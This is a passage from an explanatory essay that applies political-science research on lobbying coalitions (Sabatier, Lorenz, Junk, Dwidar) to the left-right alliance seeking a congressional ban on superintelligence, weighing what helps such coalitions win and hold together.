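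Yandle offered a way to explain laws after they pass, but didn't test it on a sample of bills. It's also easy to find a bootlegger afterward, since almost every law makes somebody richer.

The political scientist Paul Sabatier was more interested in what keeps allies together. His "advocacy coalition framework", which he began publishing in the late 1980s, divides people's beliefs into three levels. Their deepest convictions, about human nature or the value of freedom, almost never change. Policy core beliefs are the next level down and concern a whole subject, for example how serious pollution is and whether government or the market should deal with it. The lowest level consists of opinions about particular rules and budgets, which people give up fairly easily.

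Sabatier expected allies who share policy core beliefs to stay together for a decade or more. He and his colleagues used the term "coalition of convenience" for groups that share only a position on one rule, and such a coalition is likely to break up when circumstances change. By a 2009 count, researchers had applied the framework more than 80 times, mostly in case studies of environmental and energy policy. Stable coalitions were common in those studies, but few of the subjects resemble AI.

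The signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence look like a coalition of convenience, since they share one demand for different reasons. The Pro-Human AI Declaration goes further, with 33 principles on what AI is for, who should control it and whom it must not harm. That is roughly what Sabatier meant by a policy core, but a policy core also includes the role of government, on which the allies disagree badly. Sanders wants the public to own half of each AI company and a federal department to license them, while many conservatives would distrust such a department.

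### Whether mixed coalitions win more often

Robin Phinney's *Strange Bedfellows* (2017) studied how groups that represent the poor influenced the 1996 welfare reform. Phinney argues that such groups make up for their lack of money by working with partners very different from themselves. During the welfare debate, some Republicans wanted to require states to deny extra benefits to women who had another child while on welfare. Abortion opponents feared this would lead to more abortions, and abortion-rights groups thought it punished women for having children. These allies were as far apart as any in the coalition against superintelligence. In September 1995 the Senate voted 66 to 34 to remove the requirement, and the final law left the decision to the states.

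One reform can't show whether diverse support generally helps a bill. Lorenz (2017), in *Prioritized Interests*, examined 4,757 bills introduced in Congress between 2005 and 2014. He counted the different industries and causes among each bill's supporters and subtracted the number among its opponents. Three drug companies count as one interest, while an insurer, a doctors' association and a patients' group count as three. He then estimated how this difference was related to a bill's chance of being taken up by a committee, the first obstacle it faces.

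In Lorenz's main model, each additional interest multiplied a bill's odds by about 1.034 (e^0.0331). A bill with unusually broad support had about 18 more interests behind it than one with unusually narrow support. That difference multiplied the odds by about 1.8, enough to raise a 15% chance to about 24%. Campaign contributions made almost no difference. Once Lorenz accounted for diversity, bills backed by more organizations tended to have a lower chance, so by this measure a church would help a coalition of ten unions more than an eleventh union would.

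The sponsor's position mattered much more than the allies. Among sponsors who didn't sit on the relevant committee, those in the majority party had about 3.4 times the odds of those in the minority. By the model's estimates, a bill would need about 37 additional interests to make up for a sponsor in the minority. Greg Casar will be in the majority when the new Congress meets in January, so the midterms have probably helped his bill more than any new ally could.

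Lorenz's results are correlations. He controlled for many other differences between bills, but some groups may back a bill because they already expect it to advance. A committee can also approve a bill that never becomes law, as happened with Klobuchar and Grassley's bill.

Lorenz explains in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress* that diverse support was a bigger advantage when no single party controlled both Congress and the White House, as will be the case from January. But he subtracts the opponents' diversity from the supporters', and the opponents of a ban are also diverse, including chip makers, venture capitalists and possibly construction unions.

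Diversity can also hurt a coalition's chances. *When Diversity Works* (Junk 2019) compared 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Coalitions with a wider mix of interests were significantly more likely to get the policy they wanted on issues that attracted many lobbyists, but less likely to on issues that attracted few. Junk argues that working with unlike partners takes effort and can damage a group's reputation, and that partners try harder to overcome these problems when they face strong competition. Policymakers also care more about breadth of support when many people are watching.

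The public now pays attention to AI, so this result should encourage the coalition. But much of the coalition's work will get little public attention. If Congress passed a ban, for example, an agency would have to write the definitions and tests, and the lobbyists who follow such details mostly work for companies.

Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, studied that stage, when a federal agency publishes a draft rule and invites comments before issuing the final version. She collected jointly signed comments from groups on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015, then used plagiarism-detection software to measure how much of their wording appeared in the final rules. Because some comments quote the draft, she removed the quotations from one year's comments and found that this made little difference.

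She measured two kinds of diversity. A coalition was organizationally diverse if it included different types of groups, such as a company and a civil liberties organization. It was bipartisan if it included groups that lean toward each party, such as the American Civil Liberties Union and the National Rifle Association. Organizationally diverse coalitions had much more influence on the final wording, but bipartisan ones did not.

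Dwidar's second result is the most relevant to a left-right coalition. It is discouraging, but less certain than her first. She explained in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019) that most coalitions in her data were nonpartisan or combined nonpartisan groups with groups friendly to one party. With so few coalitions joining left and right, she could easily have missed a modest advantage for those that did. Agencies also have less reason than Congress to care about bipartisan support, because they don't need 60 votes.

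Such coalitions may be getting harder to build. Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz (2021) argue in *Polarizing Pluralism* that party competition draws interest groups into one camp or the other. Crosson told the Niskanen Center that groups then take positions outside their expertise to support their party's other allies, and lose the broad coalitions they need to pass laws. A teachers' union that depends on Democrats for school funding might feel this pressure if Republicans made opposing AI their cause, and an evangelical group might feel it now.

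### What keeps an alliance together

An alliance survives if its members keep working for the shared demand, whether or not they win it. NAFTA's critics, for example, kept opposing trade agreements for decades after they lost. The cases and studies suggest five conditions that make survival more likely, but the evidence for them is uneven.

| Condition | Evidence from cases | Evidence from larger studies |
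|---|---|---|
| A narrow demand | Clinch River, SOPA and PIPA | Indirect: moderate bills advance further |
| An identifiable decision to influence | Clinch River, SOPA and PIPA | None |
| Low cost to each member's other goals | First Step Act; cloning and platform antitrust as failures | Indirect: diverse coalitions do worse on quiet issues |
| A permanent organizer | First Step Act | A study of 1,700 coalitions, though it measured success |
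| No party leader claiming the issue | Climate change, with the First Step Act as an exception | Indirect: research on party cues |

The evidence in favor of making a narrow demand comes mostly from a few cases. In a study of 1,007 bills, Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz found that moderate proposals advance further than partisan ones, but a narrow bill isn't always moderate. A ban on superintelligence would affect only one kind of AI, but it would be among the most drastic restrictions Congress has ever placed on an industry. The Declaration's 33 demands give the allies more in common than the Statement's single narrow one, but also more to disagree about.

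Lorenz and Dwidar could not have tested the second condition, an identifiable decision, because they studied only proposed bills and rules. The cases suggest that a scheduled decision gives allies a reason to cooperate and a deadline. SOPA's opponents coordinated their protest for the week before a planned Senate vote. Nobody has scheduled a vote on banning superintelligence, so the coalition could do little together for years without anyone formally leaving it. An identifiable decision does not guarantee success, since NAFTA's opponents also had one and lost.

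How much a coalition interferes with its members' other goals probably matters most. Left-wing opponents of cloning began to withdraw when the right used their names against Democratic senators, and the antitrust bill forced senators to choose between two views of online speech. Prison reform interfered much less, because an evangelical could favor shorter sentences without giving ground on abortion or taxes. Junk's finding about quiet issues fits this explanation, but she measured whether coalitions won, and the effect on members' other goals is her interpretation. A ban on superintelligence interferes little with the other goals of most of the coalition, but it would conflict with Bannon's if it came with a treaty with China.

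Better evidence supports having a permanent organizer. In Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Power to the Partners*, Dwidar describes a study of 1,700 coalitions for social, racial and economic justice. The successful ones combined members of different backgrounds and specialties with a structure that helped them learn and adapt. Someone has to maintain such a structure. Ralph Nader apparently saw the need, since the last of his 25 reforms was to "create convergent institutions". In May 2014 he held a conference to put his book's ideas into practice, with panels that paired left and right on subjects such as the minimum wage and Wall Street crime, according to Common Dreams (2014). The Future of Life Institute has the staff and money to do this work every year. This gives the alliance an advantage over NAFTA's opponents, who met over dinners, but it also makes the alliance dependent on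 one organization's donors.

How much the last condition matters depends on which leader claims the issue. Party leaders helped to divide voters over climate change, but Trump claimed prison reform and the allies still got their law. His endorsement reassured the most reluctant Republicans, while most Democrats already supported shorter sentences and voted for the bill anyway. A ban on superintelligence would therefore gain far more from a Republican president's endorsement than from a Democratic leader's.
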